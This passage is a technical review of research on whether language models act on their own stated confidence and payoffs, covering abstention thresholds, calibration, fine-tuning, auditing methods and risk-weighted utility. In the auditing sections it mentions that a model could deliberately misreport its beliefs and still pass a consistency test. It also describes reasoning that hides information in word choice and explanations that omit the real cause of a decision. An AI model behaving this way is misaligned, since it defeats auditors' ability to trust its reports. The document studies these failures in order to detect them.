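Moon then told the models how likely their answers were to be correct, to check whether the problem was only a poor estimate of that probability. Each prompt showed a model its own answer, stated the chance that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the average was 0.04. It rose to 0.18 when the prompt contained the same numbers but no question or answer. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the test does not show what they would do if they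 could calculate first. Moon cites an earlier study in which leading models chose better when the prompt split the task into answering, estimating confidence and reasoning about expected value.

Larger models respond more to a stated threshold, but not enough. In another experiment that Moon cites, four leading models abstained more often as the threshold rose. They still scored lower at the 75% and 90% thresholds than they would have by always abstaining.

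### RiskEval and the 91% threshold

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) directly compared prompting with an enforced rule. Its test, RiskEval, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and a penalty of λ points for an error. (This λ is unrelated to loss aversion.) The decision threshold is therefore λ / (1 + λ), which is about 0.909 for a penalty of 10 points and about 0.990 for a penalty of 100.

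Ten models took three exams: Humanity's Last Exam (very hard expert questions), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and GSM8K (school mathematics). The prompt asked for an answer and a confidence figure. It stated the scoring rule, with penalties from 0.1 to 100 points, but not the confidence threshold for answering. The models answered almost every question, whatever the penalty. Their stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty either, so they were not raising it to justify answering.

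A second prompt, which told the models to abstain if they were not confident enough, made almost no difference. But both prompts said "provide your best answer", which may have encouraged the models to answer. Moon's models reacted strongly to one line about the reply format, so a prompt that presented abstaining as an equally acceptable reply might have produced quite different abstention rates, though not necessarily rates that followed the penalty.

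Wang, Zhou and colleagues then applied the rule outside the model, counting a question as an abstention if the model's stated confidence was below the threshold. The table shows the results on Humanity's Last Exam for penalties of 10 or more. The researchers divided the average score by 1 + λ so that scores could be compared across penalties.

| | Average stated confidence | Choices that matched it | Score with own choices | Score with enforced rule |
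|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 85% | 18% | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 91% | 15% | −0.853 | −0.169 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77% | 27% | −0.842 | −0.185 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 88% | 37% | −0.862 | −0.295 |
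| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 94% | 49% | −0.790 | −0.369 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 |

The enforced rule improved every model's score, in most cases by more than 0.4. Yet every score stayed below zero, which any model could have earned by abstaining throughout. The rule can only be as good as the confidence figure it receives. Suppose a model states 95% confidence in a set of answers but gets only 20% of them right. With a penalty of 10, the rule lets all of them through, and they lose an average of

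0.2 − 0.8 × 10 = −7.8 points each.

Gains on this exam are therefore weak evidence that the rule picked out good answers. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero because it stated such low confidence that the rule made it abstain on almost every question. Qwen3-Next Thinking, by contrast, made choices that were only slightly out of line with its stated confidence, because its average confidence was already near the threshold. Its main problem was overconfidence, since its numbers imply an accuracy of about 94% while its calibration error suggests that the true figure was about 12%.

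On GPQA Diamond, where the models were more often right, the enforced rule again improved all ten models' scores and left nine above zero. Those scores are averages over all penalties, including some so small that a model should answer nearly everything. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* that models are most overconfident on difficult tests and substantially underconfident on easy ones. An enforced rule that relies on raw confidence would then let through too many wrong answers to hard questions and hold back too many correct answers to easy ones.

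### Correcting the numbers before applying the rule

Since the weak point of an enforced rule is the probability it receives, a developer can correct that probability first. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, tried this with Qwen3 14B. After the model answered a factual question, a second prompt showed it the question and the answer. The probability came from how strongly the model favoured the word "True" over "False" as its next word, not from a number it wrote. If z is the difference between the model's raw scores for the two words, the corrected probability is

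p = 1 / (1 + e^−(α·z + β)),

with α and β fitted to 500 questions whose answers the researchers knew. This correction changes how high the probabilities are but not which answers rank above which. To improve the ranking as well, they trained a separate copy of the model to check answers, using 8,000 examples of right and wrong ones.

The table averages results for thresholds of 65% and 85%. A correct answer scores 1 minus the threshold, a wrong one loses points equal to the threshold, and abstaining scores zero.

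| | Questions answered, TriviaQA | Errors among answers, TriviaQA | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model decides, with threshold in prompt | 79% | 43% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Rule with raw probability | 71% | 36% | −0.075 | −0.229 |
| Rule with corrected probability | 20% | 23% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Rule with trained checker | 31% | 15% | +0.042 | −0.012 |

On TriviaQA, the correction alone turned a loss into a gain. The trained checker then let the system answer more questions with fewer errors, which the correction cannot do. But the researchers had fitted everything to TriviaQA questions, and neither version beat always abstaining on NQ-Open, a second collection of factual questions. Part of that shortfall arose because automatic grading rejected some correct answers. After a partial human review, the checker's score on NQ-Open was −0.004, too close to zero to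 tell whether it gained or lost by answering.

Moon found the same problem with transfer. A correction fitted to TriviaQA and applied to PopQA did worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 75%. One fitted to PopQA and applied to TriviaQA was too cautious but still useful. Fitting a correction takes only a modest amount of data if the examples come from a matching source. For one model, OLMo 3 7B, 200 labelled questions were enough to produce a gain at the 75% threshold, but 100 were too few.

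These experiments use small or older models, and the newest in RiskEval, Gemini 3 Flash, came out in December 2025. One result for a newer model is encouraging. In Vatsa and Eiers's simulated coding task, code that used Claude Opus 5.5's probability estimates did as well as code that used the true probabilities. The task had known payoffs and a short list of actions, so this result does not show how well the model would judge its own answers on a hard exam.

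### Training small models to follow their own probabilities

Developers cannot always use a leading model, because hospitals may have to keep data on their own machines and some systems need faster or cheaper replies. Yamin and colleagues therefore asked whether fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples) could teach small models the whole decision procedure.

The study used 200 hypothetical cases, including the student at risk of dropping out, built from 20 public datasets in areas such as finance, medicine and education. Each case came with five pairs of error costs, which put the decision threshold at 9%, 17%, 50%, 83% or 91%. Each pair was described in eight ways, including as a protective measure against a loss, a bet, a choice between a sure and an uncertain payment, and an abstract ratio of costs. With two repetitions, this made 16,000 decision prompts.

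Yamin and colleagues first asked each model five times for the probability of the event, without showing any costs, and averaged the replies. In a fresh conversation, they gave the model the same evidence along with the costs, and asked for a probability and a decision. This design can reveal two failures: a decision that contradicts the probability the model has just stated, and a stated probability that changes once the model sees the costs.

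The second failure, belief distortion, can go unnoticed because the choice may still match the stated probability. Suppose the two errors are equally bad, so the threshold for offering support is 50%. From the evidence alone, a model estimates a 40% chance of dropout, which favours holding back. After reading how bad each error is, it raises its estimate to 60% and offers support, even though it has learned nothing new about the student.

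Some variation is harmless because models sample their words at random. Yamin and colleagues estimated how large the average change would be from this noise alone:

noise = √(2/π) × √(σ₁² + σ₂²/5),

where σ₁ is the spread of the probabilities stated with a decision and σ₂ the spread of those stated from the evidence alone. The division by five reflects the averaging of five replies. They then removed the noise from the observed change:

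excess distortion = √(observed change² − noise²).

For direct answers, the excess was 16 to 24 percentage points, easily enough to cross a threshold.

RiskEval found no such shift, but the results need not conflict. Its prompts always included a scoring rule, so it could detect a change when the penalty grew but not one caused by mentioning payoffs at all. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), which studied four models without extended reasoning, suggests a possible reason for the distortion. A stated number may partly reflect what the model is about to do, which would make it risky to ask for the number alongside the decision. A scaffold can avoid this by asking for the probability first, in a separate conversation that does not mention the payoffs.

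Yamin and colleagues trained each model on its own earlier probabilities, each paired with the action it implied. They never used the true outcomes, so the training could make a model more consistent but not better informed. They trained one version to give only the final probability and decision, and another to write out the calculation first.

Both versions improved, but they failed on different kinds of test prompts. The short-answer version contradicted its own stated probability less often than the untrained model in every group of test prompts. For five of the six models, its error rates in subject areas included in training and those left out were within 3 percentage points of each other. It did worse with unfamiliar descriptions of the payoffs. When training had left out a whole family of descriptions, such as all those with bets and trades, the short-answer models still contradicted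 themselves in 16% to 43% of decisions.

With written reasoning, Gemma 4 12B and the two larger Qwen models contradicted themselves in fewer than 2% of decisions with familiar descriptions. But those models already did fairly well when a prompt asked them to calculate first. With entirely new descriptions, both Qwen models and the middle-sized Gemma did worse after fine-tuning than with that prompt. They had probably learned to reproduce the calculation for payoffs they recognised, but not to extract payoffs from unfamiliar text.

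Belief distortion followed the opposite pattern. Short-answer training reduced it to between 2 and 12 points. New payoff descriptions added at most 2 points, while new subject areas doubled or tripled the distortion. A developer who fine-tunes a model on loan decisions and then uses it for medical ones should therefore check whether its probabilities have shifted, as well as whether its actions match them.

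### Recognising that a cost is missing

The untrained models rarely noticed a missing cost when they answered directly. The larger ones did better when they reasoned in writing or were shown a worked example, but none identified the missing information more than 87% of the time. Yamin and colleagues trained new versions to report which cost was missing, if any, and to decide only when both costs were given.

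| | Correctly identified what was missing | Contradicted own probability when both costs were present | Right on both counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to give short answers | 85% to 99.7% | 12% to 27% | 78% to 94% |
| Trained to write reasoning | 59% to 93% | 9% to 50% | lower than short answers for every model |
| Routed system | same as short answers | 2% to 18% | 88% to 99% for five of six models |

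Written reasoning helped the models calculate but made them worse at noticing a missing cost. Checking for missing costs and calculating in the same reply also led to worse decisions. In the routed system, the short-answer model first checks whether both costs are present. If one is missing, it names that cost and stops. Otherwise, it passes the problem to the model trained to write out the calculation for complete problems. The routed system beat the short-answer model alone in every case except the smallest Gemma, where it scored less than two points lower.

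The detection rate may be high partly because models learned to recognise the irrelevant details that replace the missing costs. Testing on descriptions absent from training guards against this, but the figures in the table combine results on those descriptions with results on ones used in training.

Yamin and colleagues also did not compare their trained models with a rule enforced in code. If the principal enters the two costs in a form, code can detect an empty field and compare the probability with the threshold without error. Training is more useful when the principal describes the costs in ordinary prose. Even then, a model could extract the costs and code could make the comparison, which would remove every contradiction between the stated probability and the action.

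### Thresholds that a model never saw in training

The transfer tests used new subjects and descriptions but the same five thresholds. To test new thresholds, Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain at thresholds of 50% and 90%, without writing a probability first. The trained model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold. It should have answered more at 30%, a more lenient threshold that it was not trained on, but it answered only 17%.

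The model's caution also depended on the prompt's wording. At a threshold of 75%, it answered 1% of questions, but adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt raised this to more than 93%. Training with four thresholds made the model answer fewer questions as the threshold rose, as it should, but did not remove its sensitivity to that sentence. Qwen2.5 7B did better in a single run and gained points at a threshold not used in training, so the failure may be specific to OLMo.

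Terven and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good replies instead of showing it examples. The model produced eight replies to a question, and training compared each reply's score with the average of the others. With a threshold t, a correct answer scored 1 − t and a wrong one −t. If all the replies are answers, t lowers every score equally and cancels out of the comparison, so a model that never abstains learns nothing about the threshold. Training still raised Qwen3 14B's score on TriviaQA from −0.141 to between −0.027 and +0.009, depending on the method. The enforced rule with a corrected probability scored +0.024 with no model training.

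### Which method suits which model

A prompt is usually enough to make a reasoning model's choices follow the stated numbers, provided the model receives all the probabilities and payoffs and calculates before it chooses. The same is true of capable small models such as Gemma 4 12B and Qwen3.5 9B, although a program should still check the decision against the stated numbers.

When a model has to judge its own answers, prompting is not enough to make its choices follow its stated confidence, even for reasoning models. On Humanity's Last Exam, with penalties of 10 points or more, the choices of DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking matched its stated confidence only 12% of the time. An enforced rule is the better option, using probabilities corrected on a few hundred examples from the same kind of task. If the model states its confidence in words, this approach needs no access to its internals, so it suits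 models available only through an online service. When there are no examples for correcting the probabilities, abstaining or passing the case to a person is safer than trusting the model's confidence on hard questions where errors are serious.

Fine-tuning makes the most sense for the smallest models, which often fail even when prompted to calculate. It works best when the developer knows in advance how the payoffs will be described and can train on those descriptions. The routed system is the strongest tested option for a small model that must also detect missing costs in ordinary text.

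## What stated probabilities and payoffs reveal to an auditor

A program can easily check whether a model's choice follows from the probabilities and payoffs it wrote, but finding out whether those numbers influenced the choice is much harder. A model could settle on an action for some other reason and then write a probability that fits, and the record would look the same. The difference matters to a hospital reviewing a missed diagnosis, because giving the model better information about the patient helps only if the model based its choice on the odds it wrote.

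### Comparing stated probabilities with choices and outcomes

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, proposed a test that works without knowing how a model values the possible results. If a stated probability is the belief behind a model's choices, two conditions should hold:

- Once an auditor knows the stated probability, the choice gives no further information about the outcome.
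- As the stated probability of an event rises, the model shifts towards actions that suit the event.

Suppose a model states a 30% chance of heart disease for each of 100 patients and diagnoses 40 of them. If the number contains everything the model inferred about their hearts, those 40 should be ill about as often as the other 60. If 20 of the 40 turn out to be ill but only 10 of the 60, the model told the patients apart in a way that its number did not show. The first condition therefore requires that

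P(ill | stated probability, choice) = P(ill | stated probability).

An overconfident model can pass the test because its stated probabilities don't have to be accurate. Risk aversion can't explain a failure. A cautious model might diagnose every patient to whom it assigns a 30% chance of illness, or none of them, but caution alone would not lead it to pick out the ones who are actually ill.

The researchers applied the test to hypothetical one-shot diagnoses. Two tasks (heart disease and diabetes) used data from real patients and survey respondents, and two (fever and colic in children) used statistical models that a paediatric expert had built. Each language model read a short description of a patient and gave a probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide. Each task had 200 cases, with five repetitions.

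All 16 combinations of model and task failed the first condition. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers predicted the true diagnosis from the stated probability alone, then from the stated probability and the model's choice together. The table shows how much adding the choice reduced the squared prediction error.

| | Heart disease | Colic | Fever | Diabetes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
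| GPT-5, high reasoning | 9.9% | 6.9% | 1.9% | 0.9% | 4.9% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 18.4% | 6.3% | −0.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 22.4% | −3.5% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 5.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 14.6% | 11.1% | 5.0% | about 30% | 15.2% |

Yamin and colleagues conclude that the discrepancies are small for the strongest models. The averages support this, but for heart disease the choice improved predictions by 10% to 22% even for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. Only half of the 16 improvements were clearly above zero.

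The models did better on the second condition. Choices clearly rose with the stated probability in 9 of the 16 combinations, and only Llama 4 Scout on fever clearly violated the condition. In the other six, including all four for diabetes, choices may not have responded to the probability at some point in its range.

Some of the failures on the first condition may come from noise. When a model answered the same prompt repeatedly, its probabilities had an average standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. Suppose the evidence supports 25% for one patient and 35% for another, but the model happens to write 30% for both. Its choices, made in a separate conversation, will still tend to favour diagnosing the second patient. The choices then add information to the stated probabilities, even though both came from the same judgement. Correcting the probabilities for systematic over- or underconfidence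 did not remove the failures, but such a correction doesn't remove random variation. Averaging several answers before running the test would help distinguish failures caused by noise from the rest.

A model could pass the test with numbers that are unsafe to use. If it halved every probability before writing it down, it would still satisfy both conditions, because the halved numbers would contain the same information and put the patients in the same order. But it would report 10% for a patient whose risk it had judged to be 20%, and anyone who acted only on risks above 15% would miss that patient. Yamin and colleagues also warn that a sufficiently sophisticated model could deliberately misreport its beliefs and still pass.

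### Sixteen questions about the same case

An auditor can deal with noise by asking many questions about the same case and looking for a single belief that explains all the answers. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies this method to nine models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5.6 Terra. It uses 500 hypothetical one-shot cases in each of three domains: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the secret werewolf in transcripts of the party game Werewolf, and forecasting which version of a social-science experiment would produce the higher average result.

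Each case came with 16 questions. Three asked how likely the event was, and one asked for a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient. The other twelve presented four trade-offs in three forms each. For example, these three instructions should all lead a risk-neutral chooser to act when the probability of disease is above 10%:

- Screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 10%.
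- Missing the disease is 9 times as costly as screening a healthy patient.
- A bet wins 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all of a model's answers about a case. For each decision question, they fitted

log[P(act) / P(not act)] = a + b × log[z / (1 − z)],

where b is positive, so a higher z always makes acting more likely. The value of z at which the model is equally likely to act or not is its actual threshold for that question. In new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then did the same in reverse.

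For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Allowing two hidden numbers per case instead of one did not detectably improve the predictions. For the best models, simply asking for a probability kept over 90% of the predictive power of the whole set of questions, but it was much worse at predicting the choices of weaker models.

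Smolin and Wilder also checked whether decisions carried information about the true outcome beyond what z provided. For capable models, this extra information was below 5% on their measure, which is consistent with noise having caused some of the failures in the medical tests. But they had inferred z partly from those same decisions, which may have made the extra information look smaller.

Weaker models applied different thresholds to equivalent instructions, a problem that the belief test can't detect. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take the same action in another form. Their answers still followed a common belief, but they did not convert it consistently into a probability or an action. GPT-5.6 Terra came closest to the instructed threshold in every form of the instruction. An auditor can therefore use a weaker model's numbers to see which cases it considered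 riskier, but shouldn't assume that a model that stated 12% acted as an instructed threshold of 10% required.

The stated number also depends on the reasoning before it. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five pieces of reasoning for each of 30 cases per domain, then asked for a probability five times after each piece. Differences between the pieces of reasoning accounted for about half the variation in the answers to a case. If an auditor later asks a model what probability lay behind a past decision, the answer may therefore come from a different line of reasoning. The record needs to include the number and the reasoning from the run that made the decision.

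### Whether written reasoning gives the real cause

Keeping a model's reasoning helps an auditor only if the reasoning is faithful, meaning it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, describe three ways reasoning can be unfaithful. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification. It may need to write something to compute the answer, even though the words don't describe the computation. Or it may use its choice of words to encode information that a reader can't see. Each failure needs its own test, and none of the three leading developers they audited (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) reports a full set of tests. OpenAI's published evaluation of GPT-6 Astra suggested that its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios, so newer models are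 not necessarily easier to audit.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested whether a model's answer depends on the steps it writes. They took a correct solution, altered one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. On school mathematics, Gemma 2 9B ignored the altered step and still reached the right answer 94.5% of the time. On harder reasoning problems, it followed the altered step to a wrong answer 40.9% of the time. The models tested were small and older, and ignoring a mistake is often good. But the last step of an expected-value scaffold, comparing two expected costs, is easy arithmetic, so a model may do it without relying on the sums it has written.

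An auditor could test whether a model's choice depends on a probability recorded in its scaffold by changing that probability from 20% to 2% and letting the model continue. If the choice stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the number.

The best evidence in favour of written explanations comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of similar cases about health, business and ethics. Other models tried to predict the tested model's answer to the second case from its answer to the first, with and without its explanation. The measure of success was

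(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without),

which is the share of possible improvement that the explanation delivers. It ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, which suggests that they contain some genuine information about how the model decides.

However, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predicting models. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men rather than swerve into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. An auditor who read only the first reply would have inferred a plausible but wrong rule for the model's choices.

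An explanation can also use correct facts but leave out the one that mattered. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of simulated job, loan and university applications that differed in one detail. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applications from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical applications. When the religious detail changed its decision, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time. In one pair, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as decisive against one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other.

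Clinical explanations show a similar gap between the reasons models cite and the reasons behind their answers. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026), only 19% of the symptoms and 32% of the anatomical terms that models cited drove their answers. Agreement across repeated runs did not guarantee that the cited reasons had driven the answers.

### Stated payoffs

Less evidence exists on stated payoffs, but they seem open to the same problem. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to make hypothetical choices for 100 fictional people, each with random preferences over five attributes of, for example, a condo. The models saw only example choices, not the preferences. The researchers then asked the models how heavily they weighted each attribute and compared the replies with weights inferred from the models' choices. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) gives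 the correlations as 0.54 and 0.50. The models clearly had some access to how they weighted the attributes, but their reports accounted for less than a third of the variation in the inferred weights.

*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) shows that a model's reports can be unreliable even when its choices are good. Partway through similar training, Qwen3 32B's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the target preferences, but its reported weights correlated at only 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. Later in training, the two correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A principal who saw only the choices would have noticed a modest improvement and could not have known how inaccurate the earlier reports were.

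A principal is safer supplying the payoffs than relying on a model's account of what it weighs. When the model has to supply them, an auditor can vary one payoff at a time and check whether the model's choices change in proportion to its stated weights.

### Three separate audits

An auditor can check a scaffold's arithmetic, inputs and list of outcomes. Passing one check gives little assurance about the others.

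| Audit | What the auditor does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Recalculates the result from the recorded numbers and compares it with the action | Numbers that are wrong |
| Inputs | Compares probabilities with repeated answers and real outcomes, and payoffs with the principal's own figures | Outcomes that nobody listed |
| Omissions | Compares the recorded actions and outcomes with an independently written list | Outcomes missing from both lists |

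A program can check the arithmetic behind every decision. It would catch replies in which a model states an expected value and then chooses against it, as Mikaelson and colleagues found in many older models. But it can't show why the model wrote those numbers. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) makes the same point about checklists for medical answers, which can confirm that an answer is complete and correct even when the stated reasoning did not cause it.

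**Inputs.** The simplest check is to ask for the probability again, in a new conversation that leaves out the payoffs, since mentioning them can shift the estimate. Another is to change a detail that should not matter, as Arcuschin and colleagues did. A third needs no outcome data and relies on the fact that an overall probability must equal the weighted average of its parts. Suppose a model puts a patient's risk of heart disease at 30%, and says the patient has an even chance of having high blood pressure. If it puts the risk at 60% with high blood pressure and 20% without, the average is

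0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%,

so at least one of the four numbers is wrong. Yamin and colleagues ran this check on their medical tasks and typically found much larger inconsistencies than in a conventional statistical model. Models that did well on the belief test did not necessarily do well here.

Omitted outcomes are the hardest problem to audit, because the recorded numbers cover only the outcomes the model listed. Using another language model to find omissions may not help much. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) cites evidence that model judges do little better than chance at detecting incomplete justifications of decisions that follow fixed rules. It may work better to have someone who knows the task use past complaints and incident reports to list the possible outcomes before seeing the model's list. Arcuschin and colleagues face the same limit in their search for hidden influences,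 which can find only factors that a person or model thought to test.

An omission can reverse a decision that passes the other two audits. For the student adviser, needless support costs 100 and a missed dropout 1,000, which puts the threshold for support at 9.1%. Suppose the model states 12%, the estimate is accurate and the calculation is correct. But suppose also that needless support embarrasses some students, and 5% of those who would have stayed drop out because of it. Each dropout costs 1,100, so this adds 0.05 × 1,100 = 55 to the cost of a false alarm. The threshold becomes

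155 / (155 + 1,000) ≈ 13.4%,

and the adviser should hold back.

### How decisive is 12% against a threshold of 9.1%?

Even without that omission, the 12% is less decisive than it looks. At 12%, the expected cost is 88 for support and 120 for holding back, which seems a comfortable margin. But suppose the auditor asks the model the same question in five new conversations and gets answers from 7% to 16%.

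| Stated chance of dropout | Expected cost of support | Expected cost of holding back | Cheaper action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 93 | 70 | Hold back |
| 8% | 92 | 80 | Hold back |
| 12% | 88 | 120 | Support |
| 13% | 87 | 130 | Support |
| 16% | 84 | 160 | Support |

Two of the five answers lead to the opposite action, so whether the student gets help depends partly on which answer the model happened to give. The answers have a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points, less than half the average that Yamin and colleagues measured in their medical tasks, although those tasks covered a much wider range of probabilities.

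If the five answers are equally credible, it makes sense to average them. Expected cost changes in proportion to the probability, so only the average matters for choosing between these two actions. The average here is 11.2%, which still favours support, but by about 23 instead of 32. When the average is this close to the threshold, calling the student or passing the case to a person may be worth the extra cost.

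Averaging reduces noise but not bias. If the model overestimates the risk for every student with poor attendance, all five answers could be too high. To detect this, the auditor would need to know what happened to similar students, and to many of them if the estimate is near a threshold. Telling a true rate of 12% from one of 9.1% with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) would take outcomes for about 500 students to whom the model gave a similar probability and who did not receive support that changed the result.

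### What an enforced rule guarantees

When a rule is enforced, code computes the action from the recorded numbers, so those numbers certainly determined the choice. But an auditor can't tell from the rule what caused the numbers. Anything that would have influenced the model's decision can still influence its probabilities, payoffs or list of outcomes.

Suppose a lender's code rejects applications when the model's estimated chance of default is above 10%. The model estimates 9% for an applicant who writes formally and 11% for one with the same finances who writes casually. The code accepts the first and rejects the second, and the calculation in both records is correct. This is a realistic worry because Arcuschin and colleagues found that two Gemma models approved formally written loan applications 3 to 4 percentage points more often than casual ones, usually without citing tone as a reason.

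The enforced rule does make such a bias easier to measure. If the auditor submits the same application in both styles, they can see a difference between 9% and 11%, and also one between 4% and 6%, which wouldn't change the decision. With only yes-or-no decisions, the auditor could detect the bias only in the few pairs that fell on opposite sides of the threshold, and might need hundreds or thousands of pairs to find it.

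## When maximising expected value is not what the principal wants

An agent that has accurate numbers and always chooses the option with the highest expected value can still make choices that its principal would reasonably have refused. Whether this is a failure depends on whose risk attitude the agent ought to follow, which can't be determined by testing the agent.

Suppose a person has $100,000 and logarithmic utility. Their agent can accept a sure $45,000 for them, or an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. The gamble has an expected value of $50,000, so a scaffold that works in dollars takes it. The person's expected utility from the gamble, calculated from their final wealth, is

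0.5 × ln(200,000) + 0.5 × ln(100,000) ≈ 11.8595,

which is the utility of having about $141,400 for certain. The gamble's certainty equivalent is therefore about $41,400, and by taking it the agent leaves the person roughly $3,600 worse off than the sure sum would have.

Someone with log utility and more than $202,500 in wealth should prefer the gamble. A prompt that describes only the two options therefore omits the wealth figure needed to choose between them, just as the pension fund prompt omitted the return the fund needed.

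If the principal's wealth and utility function are known, a scaffold can account for their caution by replacing each payoff with its utility to the principal and keeping the rest of the procedure the same. This example is therefore not an argument against scaffolds in general.

### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

Some people value every dollar equally and would still rather have the sure $45,000. According to expected utility theory, they are making a mistake. The philosopher Lara Buchak disagrees. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises her alternative, risk-weighted expected utility, in which a rational person may also decide how much the worse outcomes should count. For a gamble with two outcomes, the formula is

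REU = u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where p is the probability of the better outcome and r is the person's risk function, which runs from 0 to 1. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², someone who values every dollar equally puts the gamble at

0 + 0.5² × $100,000 = $25,000.

Under this risk function, a gamble is worth what the person would get on average if they played it twice and kept the worse result. Here they would keep a win only if they won both times, which happens a quarter of the time.

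With more than two outcomes, the calculation starts from the worst one and adds each improvement, weighted by r of the chance of doing at least that well. Buchak's example is a choice between a dull, stable job with a utility of 4 and a start-up. The start-up has a 20% chance of failing (utility 1), a 50% chance of moderate success (4), a 29% chance of great success (6) and a 1% chance of amazing success (7). Its expected utility is 4.01, just above the stable job. With r(p) = p², it falls to

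1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 ≈ 3.10,

and the stable job wins easily. An exponent above 1 makes a person risk-averse and one below 1 makes them risk-seeking. Anyone who writes the formula into code should check the direction, because a slip would turn a cautious agent into a reckless one.

A sharper utility curve could explain the choice of job just as well, but not the choices in the Allais paradox, on which Buchak's case rests. In this version, the outcomes are in units of utility:

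| | 89% chance | 10% chance | 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure prize | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gamble | 100 | 200 | 0 |

With r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 0.99² × 100 + 0.1² × 100 = 99.01, so the person takes the sure prize. If both options instead pay nothing in the 89% case, the former sure prize is worth 0.11² × 100 = 1.21 and the gamble 0.1² × 200 = 2, so the person gambles. Many people make this pair of choices, although under expected utility a payoff that both options share cannot affect which is better.

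The main objection, which the same numbers illustrate, is that this person would pay to avoid free information. Suppose they could find out for free, before choosing, whether the 89% case has come up. If it has, the choice makes no difference. If it hasn't, the gamble has a 10 in 11 chance of paying 200, which is worth about 165 to them, so they gamble. Finding out therefore commits them to the gamble, but beforehand they value the gamble at 99.01 and the alternative at 100. They should be willing to pay up to 0.99 units not to find out. This aversion to information would be an odd trait to build into an agent that spends much of its time looking things up before it acts.

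The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Risk and Rationality*, Buchak's book on the theory, describes two replies. The first is that people who can foresee their own choices may be right to pay, because they know they would not stick with the sure prize once they had the information. The second is that they can settle on a plan at the start and keep to it, so nobody can exploit them. Keeping to a plan is probably easier for software than for people, since code can hold the plan fixed, but the agent would then have to act against what it prefers once it has the information.

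The theory has other drawbacks. In a reply to two critics, Buchak maintains that it is sound but accepts that their arguments "highlight some costs". One of the critics, Rachael Briggs, argues that people who follow the theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying their decisions. This is a practical problem for a scaffold, because the value of a bet can depend on the other bets the principal already holds, so code cannot always score each decision separately. In *Risk writ large*, Thoma and Weisberg (2017) also question how well the theory handles the Allais paradox. They find that Buchak's model becomes risk-seeking under one natural way of describing the outcomes more fully.

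An agent's designer doesn't have to settle this dispute. A principal who gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and understands the expected value they give up by doing so, is not obviously confused. There seems to be little reason for an agent to overrule them just because its scaffold uses a different formula.

### Proxy agents and off-the-shelf tools

Whether an agent should copy its principal's risk attitude is a separate question from whether that attitude is rational. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) compare two ways of building an agent. A proxy agent represents its user and takes the risks the user would take. With an off-the-shelf tool, the developer sets or tightly limits the risk attitude, and users pick a tool from a menu.

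| | Proxy agent | Off-the-shelf tool |
|---|---|---|
| How it benefits the user | It acts as the user would | It follows best practice and tested strategies |
| How the user controls it | The developer fits it to the user | The user makes an informed choice from the menu |
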